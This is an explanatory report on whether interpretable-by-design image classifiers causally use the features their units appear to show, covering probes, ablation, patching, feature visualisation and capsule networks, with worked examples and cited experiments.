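# Whether interpretable-by-design vision networks use the features they appear to show

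## What it means for a network to use a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as the ten digits or a few hundred species of bird. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before it. The arithmetic uses many adjustable multipliers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures.

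Many vision networks start with convolutional layers. Each has a set of kernels, or filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often three by three or five by five. The layer slides each kernel over the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at every position, and adds up the products. A kernel with positive weights in its left column and negative weights in its right column therefore produces large sums wherever a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right. The next layer applies its own kernels to those sums, and later layers continue in the same way. In an ordinary network, nobody chooses what these intermediate values should represent, and most of them have no obvious meaning.

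People can train a network for accuracy alone and try to explain it afterwards, or they can make it interpretable by design, so that its parts can be read without a separate explanation method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects the design approach with decision trees and linear models, many of them small enough to read in full. Building vision networks this way is more ambitious. Some of these networks compare the image with prototypes, which are learned vectors shown to people as patches of training pictures. Others pass their predictions through internal values with names like "wing colour". In this report, a "unit" is any single part of a network that a person can read or alter, such as a filter, a prototype or a named value.

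### Rudin's case for readable models

The general argument for the design approach comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She describes the usual explanation of a finished network as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. For example, an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.

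Rudin also raises a worse problem, which is that an imitation can match a model's outputs and still rely on different features. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race appeared in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula containing race can reproduce scores computed from age and history alone. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image's score, have a similar problem. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

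Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose columns already mean something. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. Rudin grants that readable models take more labour and computation to build, and that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision.

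Rudin writes that interpretable models supply explanations that are "faithful to what the model actually computes". This is plainly true of a rule list, because the data already include names such as "age" and "prior offences". A vision network receives only pixels. Its designers can expose an intermediate unit and guarantee that the score depends on it arithmetically, but someone still has to describe what the unit represents, and that description can be wrong in the same way as ProPublica's formula.

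### Four claims about one unit

Suppose a network sorts photographs of birds, and one unit takes its highest values on birds with yellow breasts. A person who calls it "the yellow-breast unit" might be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim about a unit is that it looks meaningful, meaning that people who see its top-scoring photographs agree on what they have in common. This agreement depends on the people and the choice of photographs as much as on the network. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that top-scoring examples suggest plausible stories even for arbitrarily chosen combinations of neurons. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They searched the vision model DINOv2 for a feature that responds to Brazil and found one that was active on their pictures of Brazilian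 scenes. However, the images that activated it most in the large ImageNet collection were of lamps.

A stronger claim is that the unit encodes the property, meaning that the unit's value is enough to work out whether the breast is yellow. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that later parts of the network use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

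Another claim is that the network causally uses the property, meaning that changing the property inside the network changes the output. Most people mean this when they ask what a classifier "looks at". It is also the claim people most easily infer from a picture of a unit, even though the picture doesn't support it.

The last claim, that the network's structure matches causes in the world, does not follow from the other three. Rudin recounts a case in which a medical network picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images. The word records which machine took the picture. It can affect the network's output even though it does not cause disease.

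### Interventions and ablation

To test whether a network causally uses a feature it encodes, researchers intervene on the network. They set a unit to a chosen value, run the rest of the network from there, and compare the output with the original. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that anyone can rerun a network on the same input with one number changed, whereas a clinical trial cannot show what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

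The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit, usually by setting its value to zero, though some researchers use its average over a dataset. Zeroing a unit destroys all the information it carried, relevant or not. In activation patching, researchers store a unit's value from a run on one image and write it into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching because the two inputs can differ in a single respect, so the experiment traces only that difference.

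Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on a vision network that counts objects, and found that a probe alone would have located the count in the wrong place. The network was a vision transformer, which keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token for the whole image. They trained it to count one to ten black squares and rectangles on a plain background until it made no errors. In the last layers, a probe on a single object's token could read the total count more than 90% of the time, but when they copied such a token from a two-object image into a one-object image, the network still answered "one". In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the token of a square that appeared in both images was enough to change the answer from "one" to "two".

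### Necessary and sufficient

Interventions can test whether part of a network is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary if the behaviour disappears when someone removes the part, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. In practice, researchers test sufficiency for a set of units at once. They take an input on which the behaviour is absent and replace those units' values with the values from an input on which it is present.

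*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment on an image classifier. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the researchers took 100 test images that the network classified correctly and zeroed the eight filters that their method had tied to that class. Accuracy on these images fell from 100% to 61.7%, while zeroing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. The gap between chosen and random filters grew with the number of filters zeroed, from 11.2 points for three to 34.7 for eight. Amplifying chosen filters also changed the network's predictions far more often than amplifying random ones.

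So the network does use those filters. But on more than six in ten images, it still gave the right answer after they were removed. The set was not necessary for those images because other filters were sufficient.

Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against going from "changing these units changes the behaviour" to "these units are *the* mechanism", since another set might do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a unit late in the network has already received the results of everything before it. Copying in its value may restore the behaviour simply because the value contains those results, just as copying in the output score would restore the output.

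### Two small examples

Two formulas make these distinctions exact. Each has two internal values, a for "yellow breast" and b for "black cap". In this example, every bird in the data has both features or neither, so b always equals a.

In the first network, the score is 2a + 0b. A probe on b detects the cap without error. It also predicts the score without error, because the score equals 2b on every image in the data. But the network multiplies b by zero, so it doesn't use b to compute the score. For a bird with a black cap and no yellow breast, the score would be 0, while the formula 2b would give 2. Rudin's account of race and COMPAS describes the same situation with less exact correlations.

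In the second, the score is max(a, b), the larger of the two values. For a bird with both features, a = b = 1 and the score is 1. Removing either feature alone sets its value to 0, but the score stays at 1 because the other value is still 1. A researcher who ablates units one at a time and reports those that change the score will therefore report neither, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

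| Intervention | Score = 2a + 0b | Score = max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a = b = 1, change nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set b to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start with a = b = 0, set a to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Start with a = b = 0, set b to 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the row where b is set to 0, neither formula's output changes, even though one formula uses b and the other ignores it. The formulas give different results in the bottom row, where b alone is switched on.

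The second formula matches an example from the philosophy of causation, which Mueller retells. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If just one of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one rock at a time reveals no cause. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this structure as an OR gate and compare it with an AND gate, where the output needs both inputs. In an AND gate, removing one unit at a time identifies both units, but switching on one unit at a time identifies neither.

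It is less clear how often this happens in real networks. Language models contain backup components that compensate when the usual one is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original component's importance was understated but still detectable. In the pure case, several active units each suffice, so ablating any one alone has no visible effect. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated this in a large language model. Effects in networks are usually additive, so a null result from ablating one unit is some evidence that the network does not use it, though the evidence is weak where redundancy is likely.

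Ablating sets of units can reveal redundancy that single-unit ablations miss, but a layer of only 20 units has 1,048,575 non-empty sets. Mueller suggests building sets greedily, one unit at a time, and switching units on as well as off. Huang and Chang's counting network shows why testing sets is useful. They found that late object tokens are inert, which could in principle be a case of max(a, b), where changing one token has no effect because the others are enough to maintain the count. In a four-object image, however, they copied the rectangle's token together with a square's, and the count still did not change in the last three layers. This makes redundancy between those tokens unlikely, but it does not rule out redundancy across the rest of the image, where the background tokens also encoded the count.

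### Values that never occur

Setting b to 0 while a stays at 1 puts the network in a state that no image in the data produces. This is harmless in 2a + 0b, because nothing downstream depends on b. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat changes that later computation ignores as harmless for most purposes. Such a change becomes a problem when later computation reacts to it in a way it never would to a real input.

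Replacing neurons' values with their averages can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Mueller repeats an example of Neel Nanda's in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a point the pair never occupies. Setting units to zero can cause the same problem, unless they are normally at zero. Filters like those in the CIFAR-10 experiment come close to this exception, because the network has already replaced their negative outputs with zero. It is not unusual for one such filter to output zero on an image, but it might be unusual for eight related filters to do so together on a clear picture of a horse.

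Grant and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand in which an intervention "works" for the wrong reason. It has four inputs, h1 to h4, and three middle units, each of which passes on its value if positive and otherwise gives 0:

- u1 = 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5
- u2 = h2 − 0.5
- u3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The score is their sum, and a score above 0 means class A. Class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 through u1 and 0.5 through u2. Class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. u3 gives 0 on all four inputs.

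Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This is a common way to test whether a direction inside a network carries a distinction, but no real input has −0.5 as its last entry. On the altered input, u1 and u2 give 0, u3 gives 0.5, and the network outputs "class A". The change turns B into A as intended, but entirely through u3, which contributes nothing on any real input. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state back to the nearest blend of the two genuine class A inputs, the effect disappeared.

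An intervention can change a network's output through a pathway that normal inputs don't activate, and measuring how far the altered state lies from normal ones may not reveal this. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested such measurements by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on them. Two standard distance measures did poorly at identifying those interventions. On a task about pronouns, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the misleading interventions tended to lie closer to normal states than the sound ones. Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on individual units outside their normal range, but a restricted search in a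 fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced about 30% on one task. Nobody has run the equivalent check on vision networks designed to be interpretable, so it is safer to test them with values copied from real images and more than one kind of intervention.

### A definition from 2026

Researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose that a model is interpretable to a user when the two reach the same result from the same input, once someone has translated the model's terms into the user's. They require this for every possible input. Agreement on a dataset would not be enough, because on the bird data above, a user who believed that "score = 2b" would match the network on every image and still be wrong about how it works. But nobody can check every input, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black or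 white pixels allows about 10^30 pictures.

A definition from August 2026 puts interventions at the centre. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, wrote it for language models, and for one in particular, Steerling-8B, which their company Guide Labs trained. They call a model inherently interpretable with respect to a stated kind of explanation and a stated family of interventions, and they say outright that this does not make every neuron understandable. Three of their conditions are causal:

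- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, before anyone runs the intervention, how much the output will change. The prediction may miss the observed change by no more than a tolerance ξ.
- Validity: the interventions produce states that training covered.

The human description of each variable also has to be accurate, and the described variables have to account for a stated share of the prediction.

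Nativeness requires an explanation to be part of the network's own computation. This rules out most explanations added after training, since a probe or an imitation model sits outside that computation. A readable unit on the path to the output easily meets the requirement. Madsen and colleagues name the concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named values through which a prediction must pass, as an older design that has nativeness, and also exact agreement if the named values add up to the score.

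Agreement is harder to satisfy than it sounds. For 2a + 0b, an explanation that credits 2 to a and 0 to b predicts every row of the table exactly. For max(a, b), no pair of additive credits does. When both features are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each should get 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The best compromise credits a third to each feature and is off by a third for each of these three removals. The error comes from the additive form of the explanation, since the formula itself is easy to read.

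Image classifiers are most likely to fail the validity condition. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words, so an experimenter can delete words without putting the model in an unfamiliar state. An ordinary image classifier trains on whole photographs with all its units running, so removing part of the image or zeroing a unit can put it in a state it never encountered in training. Even 2a + 0b, which passes on agreement, fails on validity, because its training data never separated a from b. That failure doesn't matter when we can read the formula and see what happens if only one of them changes. But in a network with millions of weights, an experimenter who zeroes a unit can't see how the later layers will respond.

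## Pictures of kernels and of what single units respond to

### Drawing a first-layer kernel

The weights in a network's first layer multiply pixels, so you can draw them as pixels. For a three-by-three kernel on a grey image, you paint zero as mid-grey, positive weights lighter and negative weights darker, then enlarge the nine squares. For colour images, each kernel has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue, which combine into one small colour picture.

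Take an edge kernel whose three rows all read 1, 0, −1. Its picture is a white stripe, a grey stripe and a black stripe. Now slide it along a strip of image whose three rows all read 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, where 9 is bright and 1 is dark:

- Over the columns 9, 9, 1, each row gives 1×9 + 0×9 − 1×1 = 8, and the three rows add up to 24.
- Over 9, 1, 1, each row again gives 8, for a total of 24.
- Over 1, 1, 1, each row gives 0.

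An edge from dark to bright gives −24, which most networks replace with zero. A horizontal edge gives 0 because the left and right columns hold the same values.

A picture of a kernel's weights shows what the kernel responds to because the kernel only multiplies and adds. Among patches of equal contrast, the one whose light and dark areas match the weights gives the largest sum, so the picture shows the patch that produces the strongest response. Apart from overall scale, it also determines the response to every other patch. Testing whether later layers use that response requires ablation, both for the first layer of a capsule network and for that of any other network.

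Trained first layers don't always contain clear edges. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared first-layer kernels after training on CIFAR-10 with kernels at their random starting values. Both sets showed patches of opposing colours instead of oriented edges. A score for how strongly one stripe pattern dominates a kernel averaged 1.99 after standard training and 1.73 before training, with a spread of about 0.5 in each case.

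### Why deeper kernels make poor pictures

A second-layer kernel multiplies the outputs of first-layer kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, write the general rule as

Y_i = Σ_j W_ij ∗ X_j

Here X_j is the grid of values from earlier filter j, W_ij is the small grid of weights that kernel i applies to it, and ∗ means sliding the weights over the values and summing the products at each position. If the first layer has 64 filters, every second-layer kernel has 64 grids of weights.

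Suppose the first layer has just two filters, one for dark-to-bright edges and one for bright-to-dark edges. A second-layer kernel, which has one grid of weights per filter, could have positive weights in the left column of the first grid and the right column of the second. It would respond to a bright vertical bar, which has a dark-to-bright edge on its left and a bright-to-dark edge on its right. Drawn as pictures, its weights are two grids with one white stripe each, and neither is a picture of the bar. A white square means that the kernel responds more strongly when the filter is active at that position, so readers can't interpret the square without knowing what the filter detects.

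Some newer designs apply each spatial kernel to the output of a single earlier unit and combine the outputs of different units in a separate step, as *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) explains for the ConvNeXt family. Each kernel in a deep layer is then a single grid of weights that one picture can show, but it still acts on another unit's output rather than directly on the image.

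### Accurate networks with random kernels

Gavrikov and Keuper trained standard image classifiers without changing the spatial kernels from their random starting values. They still trained everything else, including the one-by-one kernels, which only take weighted sums of the grids at each point, without using neighbouring positions.

On CIFAR-10, networks with one-by-one kernels after their spatial ones lost 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy, while networks without this arrangement lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with it lost 3.21 to 8.19 points, and ResNet-18, which lacks it, lost 35.34.

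This is because a weighted sum of two kernels' outputs equals the output of a single kernel that is the same weighted sum of the two. Neither A nor B below shows a recognizable pattern, but together they make the edge kernel from above.

| | Kernel A | Kernel B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, −2, 1 | −2, 2, −2 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Middle row | −1, 2, −2 | 2, −2, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Bottom row | 2, 1, −3 | −1, −1, 2 | 1, 0, −1 |
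| Output where each image row is 9, 9, 1 | 41 | −17 | 24 |

On a grey image, nine random three-by-three kernels are almost always enough to build any three-by-three kernel this way. Real networks usually rescale values and zero out negative ones between the two steps, so the match is no longer exact. When Gavrikov and Keuper removed those operations and gave each layer 128 times as many random kernels, their network reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary version with trained kernels.

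So a kernel that looks like noise may be part of a good edge detector, and the next layer can cancel a kernel that looks like a perfect edge or give it almost no weight. These networks did learn useful filters, but the filters exist only in the sums, so pictures of single kernels don't show them.

### Top images and optimised images

For deeper units, researchers show inputs instead of weights. The simpler method runs a large collection of photographs through the network and keeps the few that give the unit its highest values. The other method, often called feature visualisation, makes a new image. It starts from random noise, works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the unit's value, shifts each pixel slightly that way, and repeats. The raw results look noisy, so researchers add penalties that favour smoother, more natural pictures.

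Real photographs often don't separate features that occur together. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so a unit for eyes and a unit for faces can have nearly the same top images. A short list of top images also omits anything that excites the unit only moderately, which matters because many deep filters respond to several things. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes filters that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal.

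Because an image just above the cut-off counts fully and one just below it not at all, a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the pictures and make the unit seem to mean something else. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each image by exp(βs) instead, where s is the unit's value and β sets how strongly high values count, and using an image generator to draw samples from the weighted distribution. In a two-dimensional simulation, a small increase in the target value shifted the cut-off distribution by 0.0346 and the weighted one by 0.0187, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

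In principle, optimised images can show whether a unit responds to eyes or to whole faces, because an optimised image can contain eyes without a face. But these images do not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, and some of what people see in them comes from the penalties used in the optimisation.

### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a unit in Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and asked them which of two new photographs also excited the unit strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic ones optimised to excite the unit, and 92% when they were the photographs that excited it most. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are close to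 a best case, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.

A second experiment tested causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that excited a unit, each with a square covered in a different place. Participants had to say which version excited the unit more. They scored about 67% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. The pictures helped a lot when people had to recognise the kind of photograph that excites a unit, but added only about seven points when they had to say which part of it mattered. Optimised images had no clear advantage on this second task, although they are supposed to be better for it.

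### Pictures detached from behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised images have nothing to do with how their units treat photographs. In one of them, a unit A responds to feathers in photographs, while its optimised image shows a doughnut. The circuit uses an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and a small added classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image under optimisation. In simplified form, with k a large constant:

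- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

A unit can be rewired so that a classifier switches it between two signals, its original one and one that responds to doughnuts. Suppose the original signal is 7 and the doughnut signal is 3. When the classifier detects a photograph, the unit outputs the original signal, 7. When an image is being optimised to excite the unit, it outputs the doughnut signal, 3, so the procedure can raise the output only by drawing more doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. With another method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

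These networks were deliberately manipulated, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary Inception V1. In each layer, they compared the activity produced by a class's optimised image with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activity from photographs of different classes. They became more alike only in the last third. An optimised "cat" image therefore activates the cat unit largely through different processing than a photograph of a cat does.

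They also proved that the inputs giving a unit's highest and lowest values can't guarantee good predictions about other inputs, even for quite simple functions. Two formulas show why, with a for yellow breast and b for black cap as before, but now taking any value from 0 to 1:

- f = 0.9a + 0.1b
- g = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both f and g are highest, at 1, on a bird with both features and lowest, at 0, on a bird with neither, so a perfect optimised image would be the same for each. For a bird with only a yellow breast, however, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often pictures mislead in practice. The 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that pictures do carry information about ordinary units.

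### Class-selective units and ablation

Even an accurate picture of a unit leaves open how much the network depends on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average value on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on horses and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to one class only.

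Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, they found no sign that selective units mattered more. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or optimising images for single units, might be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the result holds for features such as stripes or wheels.

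Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing the average. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

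With 365 classes, the worst drop will look large partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, and the worst drops were smaller. They agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found it a good guide to the damage to the worst-hit class.

### Naming units and then removing them

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a measurement instead of a human viewer to match units to concepts. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, again trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the image positions where its value was in its top 1%. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 concepts, such as "tree" or "airplane", appeared. The match score is the area where the unit's and concept's marks overlap, divided by the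 total area they cover together. Each unit is named after its highest-scoring concept.

The scores are low by everyday standards. The unit they call an airplane detector scores 9.0%, and they report any match of at least 4%. The scores are low partly because the unit's marked area is always 1% of all positions. If airplanes filled 0.2% of them, even a perfect detector couldn't score above 20%. A separate test supported the name. The unit alone distinguished ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

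They then removed the units that mattered most to one class, which they had found by removing units one at a time on training images. For "ski resort", the top four had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The first column of results shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
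|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are therefore nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. Across all classes, removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units important to many classes also matched their concepts better than units important to one class or none.

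This is good evidence that the network uses these units, and that readable units are often among those it uses. It is weaker evidence that their names are accurate. The "snow" unit might also respond to any white ground or to bright slopes, and zeroing it would remove those responses too.

### Training without selective units

Removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed such a unit in the first place, because training shaped the rest of the network around it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized the average selectivity score. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity about twentyfold, and accuracy fell by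 two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

Networks can therefore do without class-selective units, at least once training is over. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that such units matter for learning during the first passes through the data. These results are compatible with those of Bau and colleagues, whose network had developed readable units and depended on them. A network trained differently might reach the same accuracy with units that nobody can name. For judging a particular network, the effect of removing its own units is the more relevant evidence.

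### Pictures as hypotheses

The usual defence of these pictures is that they suggest what to test. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and recommend optimised pictures for exploration but not for confirmation. Similarly, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue images, treats optimised pictures as conceptual representations of a class, not as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

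One way to check whether optimised images are useful for exploration is to make them for cases where the answer is already known. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) did this with a model that predicts human brain activity. Images optimised for a brain region known to respond to faces looked like faces. The clearest face wasn't the image with the highest predicted activity, so the study recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs. This is reasonable when the answer is known, but otherwise it favours whatever the viewer already expects.

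The next step is to change a feature and see how the network's output changes. Stevens and colleagues did this using a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a layer's values as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They first identified features from the images that activated them most strongly, then altered the ones for bird markings. The predicted species changed in a way consistent with those images.

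In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much changing a feature adds to pictures of what activates it. They raised or lowered one sparse-autoencoder feature inside a vision model, then drew the result with a decoder, an added network that turns internal values back into an image. For one bird feature, the images that activated it most suggested that it responded to pale tails, tail pose or flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white in the redrawn images.

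They then gave the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features and asked it to pick which of two new photographs activated each feature more. The table shows its accuracy for features of the vision model DINOv3, on bird photographs and on ImageNet. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evidence | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
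| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and redrawn images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-scoring images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Photographs that barely activate the feature helped more than the redrawn images, and they took almost no effort to collect. The redrawn images helped slightly on birds, where many features occur together, but slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

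The redrawn images also depend on the decoder and on how well the change to the feature works. When Gu and colleagues changed a feature of single image patches, it moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Some of the redrawn images must therefore show something other than more or less of that feature.

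## Capsule poses seen through a decoder

Gu and colleagues added their decoder to a vision model that was already complete. Capsule networks usually include a decoder from the start and train it alongside the classifier. People who say they can read what a capsule stores mainly cite the images this decoder produces.

The standard design comes from *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017). A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector (a list of numbers), whereas an ordinary neuron outputs a single number. The vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) represents the probability that some entity is present. Its direction describes the entity's form, such as its position, slant or stroke width. Sabour and colleagues call these properties instantiation parameters, and a shorter name for them is the pose.

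### From pixels to ten digit capsules

The network classifies MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Its first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 nine-by-nine kernels. The second layer also slides kernels over its input, but groups the results into eights, called primary capsules. Each point of a six-by-six grid has 32 kinds of primary capsule, 1,152 in all.

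The last layer has ten digit capsules, one per digit, with 16 numbers each. Every primary capsule sends a vote to every digit capsule, predicting what that digit's pose should be. If u_i is the output of primary capsule i, its vote for digit j is

û_ij = W_ij u_i

where W_ij is a learned grid of 16 by 8 weights. A primary capsule that responds to a slanted stroke could, for example, vote for a 1 with the same slant. Each digit capsule then adds up its votes:

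s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij

The routing weight c_ij sets how strongly primary capsule i feeds digit capsule j. Routing computes these weights separately for each image, starting with each primary capsule's output split equally among the ten digit capsules. Over three rounds, it shifts weight towards the digit capsules whose output points in the same direction as the primary capsule's vote.

The last step, called squashing, keeps the direction of s_j and brings its length below 1:

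v_j = |s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²) · s_j / |s_j|

A sum of length 3 gives a capsule of length 0.9, and a sum of length 1/3 gives one of length 0.1. The network outputs the digit whose capsule is longest.

### The margin loss and the decoder

Training minimises a penalty called the margin loss, which has one term for each digit k:

L_k = T_k · max(0, 0.9 − |v_k|)² + 0.5 · (1 − T_k) · max(0, |v_k| − 0.1)²

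T_k is 1 if the picture contains digit k and 0 if it doesn't. On a picture of a 7, a 7-capsule of length 0.7 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, and a 1-capsule of length 0.3 adds half as much. The loss is zero once the right capsule is at least 0.9 long and the others are at most 0.1. The loss depends only on capsule lengths, so it doesn't specify what a capsule's direction should mean.

To encourage the digit capsules to store pose, Sabour and colleagues added a decoder. During training, they set every digit capsule to zero except the one for the correct digit, then passed the result through three more layers that output a brightness for each pixel. They added the sum of squared differences between this output and the original picture to the training loss, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it doesn't dominate the margin loss. The decoder receives only the correct capsule's 16 numbers, so it can reproduce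 a particular person's 7 accurately only if those numbers encode how that 7 differs from others.

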